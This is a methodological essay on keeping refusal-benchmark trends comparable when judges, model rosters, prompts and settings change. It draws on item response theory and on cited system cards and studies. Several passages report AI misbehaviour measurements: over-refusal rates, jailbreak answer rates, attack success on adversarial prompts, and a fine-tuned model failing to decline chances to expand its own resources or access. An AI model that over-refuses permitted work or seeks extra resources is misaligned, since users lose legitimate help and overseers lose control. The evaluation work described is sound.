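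A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores that the product monitor tracked. On the assistant answers, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 responses, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the longer window reduced these errors from 5 to none. The method can also fail when there are too few anchors. In a simulated judge change with 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 responses, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers.

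If a benchmark's maintainers compare judges once per round, an ordinary paired comparison on the anchors is enough. Li's method is designed for continuous checking, so it is useful if they check the judge every day or after every batch, for instance during a round that takes weeks. The evidence for it comes from one preprint that used quality ratings, so they would need to test it on refusal labels first.

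The method can miss two problems that matter for refusals. It combines the anchors from all topics, so it may miss a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as medical requests. It also uses the same anchors every round, so it can't detect when a judge with a constant standard starts to mislabel a new style of response. If every anchor dates from a time when models declined by apologising, and this year's models decline by offering a safer alternative, the judge's results on the anchors will stay stable while its sensitivity on the new models falls. The maintainers can keep the old anchors to detect changes in the judge and add newly labelled responses from each round's new models to check the judge's accuracy on those models.

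## Separating a changed roster from changed behaviour

A model whose weights and settings stay the same has a fixed underlying refusal rate on a given set of prompts, though its answers may vary between runs because word choice is partly random. Behaviour changes mainly when a developer updates the model behind an unchanged API name, releases a successor, or puts a new filter in front of the same weights, as Anthropic did when it retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. Any other change in the average refusal rate comes from the choice of models or from the measurement.

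### Open-weight models as controls

Evaluators who keep a copy of a model's downloadable weights can run the same model in every round. Suppose such a model refuses 20% of prompts in spring and 26% in autumn, and the higher figure holds when they repeat the run. The six extra points must come from the judge, the prompts or the way they ran the model. To find out whether the judge is responsible, they can have the new judge label the stored spring responses. If it labels 26% of them as refusals, the change of judge explains the whole rise.

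Keeping the settings fixed is hard, particularly when another company hosts the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how extra training changed the behaviour of two small open-weight models. Readings from different server instances differed by up to about 3 percentage points. A shift of two or three points in a control may therefore reflect only a change of server.

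A change of judge can also affect the control models differently from the models they stand in for. SpeechMap's change of judge raised the "complete" share of three open-weight models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral Small and Mistral 7B) by an average of 8.5 points. It lowered the share for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, also open-weight, by an average of 6.7 points. Evaluators who used only the first three models as controls would subtract 8.5 points from every score, including Claude Haiku 4.5's, which the new judge had already lowered by 6.3 points.

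These six models were among those that changed most, so most sets of controls would distort the comparison less. Even so, controls are better for detecting a change in measurement than for correcting one. They are most informative when they include models that are recent, come from several developers and write like the models under test.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that hosted models change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 2% to 8%. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-4 also answered fewer questions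 from opinion polls, falling from 97.6% to 22.1%.

Chen and colleagues used the same prompts and settings for both versions and labelled all the responses to the sensitive questions by hand, so the fall in GPT-4's answer rate is hard to attribute to measurement. They thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but the responses alone don't show whether the weights or a filter had changed. They compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, rather than testing one model name twice.

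The study caused a dispute because many people took it as proof that GPT-4 was losing ability. Critics replied that a model can change its habits without becoming less capable, and some of the study's figures support them. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. But half the numbers in the test were composite, and the June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so it would have scored about 50% whatever its ability. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Without the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

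Chen and colleagues respond that ignoring an instruction to return only code is still a problem for users. The dispute matters less for refusals, because a refusal rate measures what a model does rather than what it could do. Still, the coding result is a warning that a rigid scoring rule can make a change of format look like a change of substance. Over the same months, GPT-4's refusals went from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology, and a phrase-matching judge might not have recognised both equally well.

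Frequent testing can help date an update. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores on standard language tasks and found two sudden changes, between March and April and between June and July. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Sudden changes separated by a stable period suggest new versions. A new judge would also change the scores suddenly, so this inference holds only while the scoring method stays the same.

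Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, provide a clearer case of the same model name being tested twice. They studied how far chatbots encourage delusional thinking in 20-turn conversations, with another model, Kimi K2, playing the user. In early October 2025, they tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an API name that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT currently uses. They compared their results with the mid-August results for the same name on SpiralBench, the benchmark whose software they had adapted.

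In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery or treating a delusion as true) as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). By October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues describe the October gap as the same order of magnitude as August's, but the ratio in their human graders' scores was only 2.6 to 1.

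The comparison used the same 14 opening prompts and GPT-5 as the judge in both months. The simulated user's later messages depended on the model's replies, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly level, which makes a change in the judge or the simulated user an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o is an imperfect control, because the researchers accessed it through a name whose underlying model OpenAI could also update. But OpenAI's own scores for conversations with delusional users rose sharply between August and October, which also suggests a real update. These results don't measure refusal, but a model could change in the same way during a refusal benchmark that uses this kind of name.

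Two versions of a model can even share a name at the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month of release. An evaluator who recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could not tell later which version produced the responses.

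Evaluators should therefore record the full version name, the date and the access path for every response. Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, an identifier that can reveal a hidden change. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) examines gateways, services that offer access to many companies' models. It counts the different fingerprints that appear during a 25-turn conversation, because a new one can indicate that the gateway has switched models while keeping the same model name.

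### Matched panels

Using a matched panel is the simplest way to remove the effect of a changing roster. If $C$ is the panel and $R_{m,t}$ is the refusal rate of model $m$ in round $t$, the average change is

$$\Delta_{\text{panel}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{m\in C}\big(R_{m,2}-R_{m,1}\big)$$

Suppose models A, B and C refuse 10%, 20% and 60% of prompts in the first round. In the second round, A and B refuse 12% and 22%, and a new model, D, replaces C and refuses 5%. The published average falls from 30% to 13%, although A and B both refused slightly more often and the panel change, which is their average change, is +2 points.

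If A and B are both open-weight models with fixed settings, their behaviour can't have changed, so those two points come from a change in the judge, the prompts or the hosting. If both are hosted models that their developers can update, the two points could come from a change in behaviour, in measurement or in both. A dated version of a hosted model falls in between, since its weights should be fixed but the developer can still change the filters in front of it.

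With enough models of each kind, evaluators can use the open-weight models as a baseline for the hosted ones. If the open-weight models' average refusal rate rises by 4 points while the hosted models' average falls by 3, the estimated change in the hosted models' behaviour is −7 points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the change in measurement affected both groups equally. Relabelling stored responses from each group with the new judge would test most of that assumption.

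### Comparing a model with its successor

A matched panel leaves out new models, so evaluators have to compare a developer's latest model with its previous one, using the same prompts, settings and judge.

The judge need not be perfect for this purpose. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change lies entirely in the judge's blind spots. In his null test, which compared two samples from an unchanged model, the difference was zero, as it should be. When behaviour does change, however, the cancellation is only partial. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the formula from the previous section gives

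$$p_2-p_1=(Se+Sp-1)(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true fall of 10 points in the refusal rate appears as a fall of 8.5 points. If the successor declines in a new style that the judge often mislabels, the measured change may even be in the wrong direction.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same settings, as a repeat of a persuasion test by the research organisation FAR.AI shows. The test measures how often models try to persuade people of various claims when prompted to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models released since the first round in August 2025, and reported the results in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. On clearly harmful topics such as terrorism, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request,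 whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases on the same topics.

The result for Gemini depends on the reasoning setting and on which model counts as the predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning, compared with 35% for its predecessor. Google released several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within a year, and their rates rose and fell with no overall trend. Google's cheaper Flash line moved in the opposite direction to the Pro line. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried nearly every time, but Gemini 3 Flash tried much less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

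Kowal and colleagues compared the rounds on the same topics but do not say whether the same judge labelled both. A change of judge is unlikely to explain a rise from 35% to 90%, but it could more easily explain part of a smaller one. For example, the rate at which the GPT and Claude models refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI rose from about zero to between 15% and 20%.

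Testing a model only with reasoning on, or only with it off, can hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would decline chances to expand its own resources or access. Compared with the same model trained only on correct advice, its share of good answers was 30.4 percentage points lower with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points lower with reasoning on.

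The access path can also change how much model generations differ. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 showed less than a sixth as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o through the API, but just under a third as much in the ChatGPT interface.

The judging still has to stay constant when the judges are human. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their four successors. People who didn't know which model they were rating scored each response for harm on a five-point scale and flagged outright refusals. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the older ones, while the newer Qwen model refused more often.

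The prompts were identical, but 17 people rated the first phase and 12 rated the second. The analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others, but if few people worked on both phases, it could not fully distinguish stricter raters from more harmful models. Having the second phase's raters also rate a sample of the first phase's responses would solve this.

The size of the change is also unclear. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, rose from 4.3% for GPT-4o to 26.2% for GPT-5 on text prompts, and from 6.7% to 27.4% on prompts with images. Yet Ford and colleagues summarise the change for GPT as an 8% increase overall but a 4% decrease on text prompts. For Claude, they report a 10% increase, although its rates rose from under 3% to between 19% and 20%. Both sets of figures show an overall rise for GPT and Claude, so the direction of the change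 is more credible than its size.

Some of the pairs aren't close successors either. The study pairs Mistral's Pixtral 12B with Pixtral Large, so the difference between them may reflect size as much as generation.

Al Hasan and Biswas provide the cleanest comparison of model generations. They tested 21 open-weight models with the same prompts, settings and two judges, and conclude that refusal behaviour is stable within model families across generations. The table gives over-refusal rates, in per cent, for the small Llama and Qwen models.

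| Benchmark | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 8.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| OR-Bench | 10.4 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| ToxiGen | 6.6 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| XSTest | 9.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Every Llama model refused more than every Qwen model on all four benchmarks, so the ranking is stable. However, refusal rates changed considerably between generations. Llama's rate on OR-Bench fell by two-thirds between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and its rate on ToxiGen more than doubled before halving. Al Hasan and Biswas's statistical tests were not significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), which is unsurprising with so few generations. Knowing a model's family may help predict whether it will refuse more than a rival, but it does not replace testing the new model.

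### Which entries to count

A developer's average also depends on how many entries it has and which models they cover. SpeechMap counted both modes of xAI's Grok 4.20 (98.2% "complete" with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off), and the lower score reduced xAI's average enough for Mistral AI to take first place among developers. SpeechMap suggests that training a model to reason can change its other behaviour, or that xAI adjusted Grok's behaviour only in reasoning mode.

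Suppose a developer has four earlier entries that average 95%. Adding only the reasoning mode would raise the average to 95.6%, adding only the other mode would lower it to 88.5%, and adding both would lower it to 90.1%. The model is the same in all three cases, so a benchmark needs to apply the same rule about which modes to include in every round.

One remedy is to average each developer's models first and then average across developers, so that a company with many releases doesn't dominate the result. On RefusalBench's benign prompts, the mean refusal rate across all 19 models is 18%, and four Claude models account for about half of it. Merging those four into one entry would lower the mean to about 13%. But a developer with one obscure model then counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users.

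Weighting by use gives a better picture of what people encounter. If $w_m$ is model $m$'s share of use, and the shares add up to 1, the weighted refusal rate is

$$R_{\text{use}}=\sum_m w_m R_m$$

Suppose one model handles 90% of use and refuses 5% of prompts, while another handles 10% and refuses 50%. The simple average refusal rate is 27.5%, but the rate weighted by use is 9.5%. If the second model's share grows to 20%, the weighted rate rises to 14% even though neither model has changed. Evaluators should therefore hold the weights fixed between rounds if they want to measure behaviour, but update them and say so if they want to know how often users meet refusals.

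Reliable figures on use are hard to get, particularly for individual modes. A rough alternative is to test each model in the mode that most people use. For example, OpenAI ran the safety tests in its August 2026 document at the lowest reasoning setting because that setting covers the vast majority of use.

### Rerunning old models in each round

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by rerunning some old models whenever they test new ones. Suppose an old model refused 20% of prompts in the last round. In the new round, it refuses 26% and its successor refuses 23%.

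| | Last round | New round |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| Successor | not yet released | 23% |

Under the same conditions, the successor's refusal rate is 3 points lower than the old model's. Comparing the successor's rate with the old model's published rate instead suggests a 3-point rise, because the old model's own rate has risen by 6 points. If the old model's weights and filters have not changed, that 6-point rise measures the change in conditions.

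OpenAI follows this practice in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The August 2026 update puts GPT-5.6 Sol in the same table as the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. On difficult prompts about disallowed content, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two models except on gore and sexual content. It warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

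The scores measure unsafe output, not refusals, and OpenAI runs the tests without its production filters. The scores therefore don't show whether the service as a whole refuses more. For older models, the table uses the latest versions, which may not be the ones OpenAI tested at launch. If a model's score differs between two cards, either the test or the model may have changed. Including one frozen version of an old model in every card would separate these two explanations.

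Rerunning old models can be inexpensive. SpeechMap spent roughly $20 per model on everything except judging, an estimate based on what it paid for its old judge. At that price, rerunning ten old models would add about $200 to a round, plus under $7 for the new judge. A good selection would include a few open-weight models as controls and the immediate predecessor of each new hosted model. Evaluators should run each new model alongside its predecessor as soon as possible, since the developer may soon withdraw the older one.

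### Linking rounds into a chain

After several rounds, few of the original models may remain. Evaluators can still build a long series by measuring how the average refusal rate changed among the models shared by each pair of neighbouring rounds, then adding up the changes. Suppose three rounds have average refusal rates of 30%, 27% and 33%. If the average fell by 5 percentage points among the models shared by rounds one and two, and by 2 points among those shared by rounds two and three, the series shows a total fall of 7 points, even though the average for all models rose by 3.

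| Round | Published average | Change in shared models | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | −5 points | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | −2 points | 23% |

The published average rises by 3 points over the three rounds, while the linked series falls by 7. The difference comes from models joining and leaving the roster, which added 2 points in the second round and 8 in the third. Perhaps the new models refused more often than the existing ones, or the models that left refused unusually rarely.

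The linked series tracks only changes in models' refusal rates after they joined the list. A new model affects it only from its second round onwards, through changes in its own rate. If every model on the list were frozen and the measurement never changed, the linked series would stay at 30%, even if each new generation refused twice as often as the last. A linked series built on matched panels therefore can't show whether new models refuse more. To find that out, evaluators can link each model to its successor using a round in which they tested both.

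Errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is $1.5\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ links, or 2.1 points after two links and 4.5 after nine. Systematic errors grow faster. If small changes to the judge or the hosting add one point to every link, the series will be nine points too high after nine links. Comparing the first and last rounds directly, using any models that appear in both, gives a check that doesn't depend on the links between them.

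Retirements can also bias the panel. Developers withdraw hosted models, but anyone with the files can keep running an open-weight model, so open-weight models may make up a growing share of the panel. Suppose a panel has five hosted models and five open-weight ones. Each hosted model's refusal rate falls by 10 points per round because of updates, and the open-weight models don't change. The first link shows a fall of 5 points. If the developers then withdraw four of the hosted models, the next link shows a fall of only 1.7 points, although the remaining hosted model is changing as fast as before. Publishing the number of hosted and open-weight models behind each link, with a separate average for each group, would let readers see that the updates had not slowed.

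## Keeping results comparable when the prompts change

Linking rounds through shared models is simplest when the prompts stay the same, but few benchmarks keep the same prompts for long. Maintainers drop prompts, add new ones and rearrange categories, and any of these can change the refusal rate.

### Why maintainers replace prompts

One reason to change the prompts is saturation, where nearly every model gets the same score. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on several public benchmarks. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, and at most 1.7% of those in two similar benchmarks, OKTest and CoCoNot. Rates this low leave little room to measure improvement in later models. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

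OpenAI added harder tests for disallowed content because its standard ones had become relatively saturated, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so scores on them are lower by design. Choosing prompts this way also favours later models. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle a different 10% of requests. A test made from the old model's failures will make the new model look far better, although the two are equally good.

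Prompts can also leak into training data once a benchmark is public. A model trained on XSTest's question about the can of coke may answer it and still refuse similar questions. Keeping prompts private reduces this risk. OpenAI describes one of its biology tests as uncontaminated because the company created it with a partner and never published it.

Policies on what models should refuse also change. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards match Fable 5's, except that they now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block the same work on compiled programs. If a benchmark counted refusals of these source-code requests as correct under the old policy, its maintainers would have to relabel those prompts or retire them.

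### New names and new content

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI merged the "harassment" category into "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test.

Building a trend by matching category names would join the old "hate" scores to the new ones even though the content has changed, and would end the "violence" series even though the same test continues under another name.

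Merging categories can change a score substantially. Suppose a model passes 90% of 200 hate prompts and 70% of 100 harassment prompts, and no prompt is in both categories. It passes 250 of the 300 merged prompts, or 83.3%, so its "hate" score appears to fall by 6.7 points. Maintainers can avoid this by recalculating the old score for the merged category. If the categories overlap, they need the result for each prompt to count shared prompts only once.

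OpenAI handles this by scoring older models on the merged category in the same table. The "hate" score falls from 0.904 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.827 for GPT-5.5 Instant, though OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. These two scores can fairly be compared with each other, but not with "hate" scores from earlier cards. The "gore" score, which fell significantly from 0.867 to 0.703, can continue the old "violence" series if the grader and policy have also stayed the same.

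Maintainers can easily trace changes to the prompts if each prompt has a permanent identifier and gets a new version number whenever its wording changes. They can then move prompts between categories and recalculate every earlier rate.

### What Anthropic's cards say about comparability

Anthropic changed some of its tests in both of its mid-2026 system cards. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, it substantially revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. Anthropic warns that where the content has changed, older models' scores may differ from those in earlier cards. It ran several older models on the revised tests but could not include Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which it had withdrawn after a US government export-control directive. Those two models' scores therefore can't be used to compare the old tests with the new ones.

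The Opus 5 card adds a set of conversations about election integrity. According to notes under its tables, older models' results also vary from previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". But on the main single-turn tests, the overall results for all four models that appear in both cards are identical to two decimal places, including their margins of error. For example, Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate is 0.59% through the API and 1.54% on claude.ai in both cards.

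Models' answers vary between runs, so Anthropic probably copied these results from the earlier card. Reusing them is fine if the prompts and grader stayed the same. If Anthropic updated either before testing Opus 5, the new model's 0.09% is not strictly comparable with Sonnet 5's 0.59%. A version number for each test would show whether it had changed, which a general warning about updates does not.

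### Comparing results on common prompts

The simplest remedy is to calculate both rounds' refusal rates using only the prompts they share. This requires results for each prompt but no statistical model. The result applies only to those shared prompts, which may not represent the whole benchmark.

If the retained prompts are the easy ones, they may hide a change. Suppose a benchmark has 60 harmless prompts that nearly every model answers and 40 on which models differ, and the maintainers retire the 40 after a dispute about policy. A new model that refuses ten more of the retired prompts than its predecessor would still show the same refusal rate on the remaining 60.

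If the retained prompts have leaked, a developer could train a model to answer them. Its refusal rate on those prompts might then fall from 30% to 10% while its rate on unfamiliar prompts stayed at 30%. Maintainers can check for this by writing private prompts to the same specification and running the old and new models on both sets. A fall that appears only on the retained prompts suggests leakage.

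Choosing prompts by their results creates a third problem. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time. It refuses 50 in the first round, and the maintainers keep those 50 because they seem the most useful. In the next round, the same model will refuse about 25 of them, so its refusal rate on those prompts appears to fall from 100% to about 50%. The maintainers can avoid this by running the model again after choosing the prompts and using the second run as the baseline.

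### Item response theory for refusals

Item response theory (IRT) is a method from educational testing for comparing people who answered different questions. Applied to refusals, it gives each model $m$ a tendency to refuse, $u_m$, and each prompt $p$ a readiness to trigger refusal, $v_p$. The probability that the model refuses the prompt is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_m+v_p)}}$$

A cautious model has a high $u_m$, and a prompt that many models refuse has a high $v_p$. When $u_m+v_p=0$, the probability of refusal is 50%. The logit of this probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equals $u_m+v_p$, so swapping one prompt for another shifts every model's logit by the same amount.

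Suppose a reference model refuses 20% of the old prompts and 35% of the new ones. A new model, which ran only on the new prompts, refuses 30% of them. The steps for estimating its rate on the old prompts are:

1. The reference model's logit is −1.386 on the old set and −0.619 on the new one, so the new set adds 0.767.
2. The new model's logit on the new set is −0.847. Subtracting 0.767 gives −1.615 for the old set.
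3. Converting −1.615 back to a percentage gives about 16.6%.

The new model would therefore refuse fewer prompts in the old set than the reference model, as it did in the new set (30% against 35%). The logit calculation only converts the result to the scale of the old series. Subtracting 15 points from 30% would give a similar answer, 15%. But for a model that refuses 10% of the new set, subtraction would give an impossible −5%, while the logit method gives 4.9%.

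### When the shift is not uniform

The calculation assumes that the new prompts shift every model's refusal rate by the same amount on the logit scale. Maintainers can test this by running several reference models, from cautious to permissive, on both the old and new prompts. The last column of the table shows the estimate for the new model based on the shift measured for each reference model.

| Reference model | Old set | New set | Shift in logits | Estimate for the new model on the old set |
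|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 0.77 | 16.6% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.75 | 16.9% |
| C | 50% | 52% | 0.08 | 28.3% |

A and B agree closely, but using C would put the new model's rate well above A's 20%. If chance can't explain a disagreement this large between reference models, the maintainers should not publish a single converted rate. They can also predict each reference model's old rate from the others and report the prediction errors.

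The shift can be uneven even if every prompt follows the formula exactly, because the logit of an average is not the average of the logits. Suppose the reference model has a 20% probability of refusing each old prompt, but 5% for half the new prompts and 65% for the other half, so its average on the new set is still 35%. A new model that averages 30% on this set would refuse 14.9% of the old prompts, not the 16.6% obtained by applying the formula to the averages. Fitting the model to results for individual prompts avoids this error.

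Prompts also differ in how sharply they separate cautious models from permissive ones, a property called discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. If the new prompts in the worked example separated models twice as sharply as the old ones, the new model's estimated rate on the old set would be 18.2% instead of 16.6%.

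Allowing each prompt its own discrimination is more realistic but needs many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this kind of formula to results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, separately for each half of their models. The 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding prior assumptions to prevent extreme estimates raised this to 68%. For a benchmark with 20 models, it is probably better to use the simpler formula and check its prediction errors.

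The old and new prompts must also measure the same tendency. In the same study, models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. AdvBench and a set of health prompts formed a separate group, which the researchers named "contextual harm". If that is a separate tendency, a single number could not link the old and new sets when a benchmark replaces general prompts with medical ones. But of the eight benchmarks, only those two labeled responses by phrase matching, so the grouping may partly reflect the judging method.

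### Prompts that stop behaving alike across models

IRT can compare two rounds only if they share models or prompts. Adding a constant to every model's tendency and subtracting it from every prompt's readiness leaves all the probabilities the same, so each round's scale has its own zero point. Shared prompts connect the scales if their readiness has not changed. Psychometricians call these prompts anchors, but we call them the "linking set" to avoid confusion with the anchor set of human-labelled responses.

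Suppose two rounds share four prompts, and each round's fit sets the average tendency to refuse among that round's models to zero. Between the rounds, a developer with several models in the benchmark starts allowing them to search source code for vulnerabilities.

| Common prompt | Readiness, first round | Readiness, second round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a computer program | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
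| Buying a can of coke | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Picking a shed lock | 1.1 | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Finding a vulnerability in source code | −0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

The first three prompts all seem 0.4 logits more likely to trigger a refusal, which means the second roster is more cautious by that amount. Averaging all four differences gives −0.1, which would make the second roster look slightly less cautious. The source-code prompt has to be removed from the linking set because otherwise one developer's new policy on one subject would reverse the finding for every model.

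Maintainers can find such prompts by comparing models from different developers that have similar overall refusal rates. Suppose one developer's models refuse a prompt 2% of the time and the others refuse it 40% of the time, a gap of about 3.5 logits. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF) and estimate it by adding a term for each combination of prompt and developer to the formula. A gap that first appears in a later round suggests a change of policy. Even a constant gap can distort the link if the developer has more models in one round than in the other.

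Reading the prompts is a poor substitute for this test. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school test questions. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups of pupils compared. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics included in the school test on purpose. A prompt removed from the linking set can therefore stay in the benchmark, and in this case it should, because it shows that the developer changed its policy. The maintainers can report its refusal rate separately.

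### Linking question banks that keep growing

Duolingo has this problem on a larger scale with its English test, which adds questions continuously. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) analyse each quarter's answers separately and use shared questions to put the quarters on one scale. They make a provisional link, remove the 10% of shared questions that fit it worst, and repeat this up to five times. The final link also limits the influence of any remaining questions that fit badly. They calculate this final link 200 times from different plausible values of the estimates, so the results reflect uncertainty about the link.

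On four quarters of data, the method's estimates of question difficulty had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, while a refusal benchmark may have 20 models. The removal step also works only if most of the shared questions have kept their meaning. If most have changed in the same way, the method may discard the stable ones.

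Running the same models on two prompt sets can link the sets even if they have no prompts in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) split large capability benchmarks into non-overlapping groups of questions, fitted each group separately, and aligned the groups using the models, which had all answered every question. For a refusal benchmark, this means running some unchanged models on both the old and new prompts, as in the worked example.

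Li and colleagues also found that ranking more than 3,000 models by IRT score instead of raw accuracy moved 23% to 31% of them by more than ten places. Evaluators who adopt IRT should therefore recalculate the scores from earlier rounds, because the change of scoring alone can reorder the models.

Another approach is to fix the scale with a permanent set of prompts and place new prompts on that scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does this with the simple one-parameter formula. When a model is too far outside the range the fixed prompts cover, the method generates new prompts near the point where that model's behaviour changes. This could keep an over-refusal benchmark useful after its original prompts stop triggering refusals.

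IRT can also separate models whose raw scores are all near the maximum. On one set of harmful requests in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated tendencies ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Because these models failed so rarely, though, a model's position in that range depends on a handful of prompts.

The choice of questions matters most for models that are nearly tied. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the half of each benchmark whose questions behaved most alike across model families, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random halves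 with the same mix typically reversed 11% to 25% of those pairs.

On the fifth benchmark, the selected half reversed 34% of the pairs, compared with 35% for random halves. No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results don't show that the original questions favoured one developer. Zheng and Yang used their selected questions to score models on knowledge and reasoning, not to link rounds of a refusal benchmark. Even so, maintainers of a refusal benchmark should try several reasonable linking sets before they report that one model has overtaken another by less than a point.

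Short linking sets would reduce the work these checks require. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on OR-Bench's hard prompts and two other benchmarks from about ten prompts chosen for each model, with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random prompts. The most informative prompts are those that a model refuses about half the time, but these may also be the most sensitive to test configuration. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found that shortened capability benchmarks are less stable than the full versions because they keep the questions whose results depend most on configuration. A linking set should therefore include some prompts that models refuse or answer more consistently.

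### When the settings change the test

Changing the system prompt, language or sampling settings can make the same prompt a different test. Anthropic's over-refusal rates show that a change of system prompt can affect some models more than others. The table compares rates on the API without a system prompt to rates on claude.ai with one, using figures from the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cards.

| Model | API | claude.ai | Shift in logits |
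|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 3.9 |

Every model refused more on claude.ai than through the API, but the shifts range from 0.5 to 3.9 logits. Fable 5's shift is very uncertain because the model refused almost nothing through the API, but the other models' shifts also differ too much for one correction to work. The system prompt may not be the only cause. For Opus 5, Anthropic averaged API results with thinking on and off, while the claude.ai results have thinking on only. A benchmark that moves from one configuration to the other should start a new series of results or run every model being compared under both.

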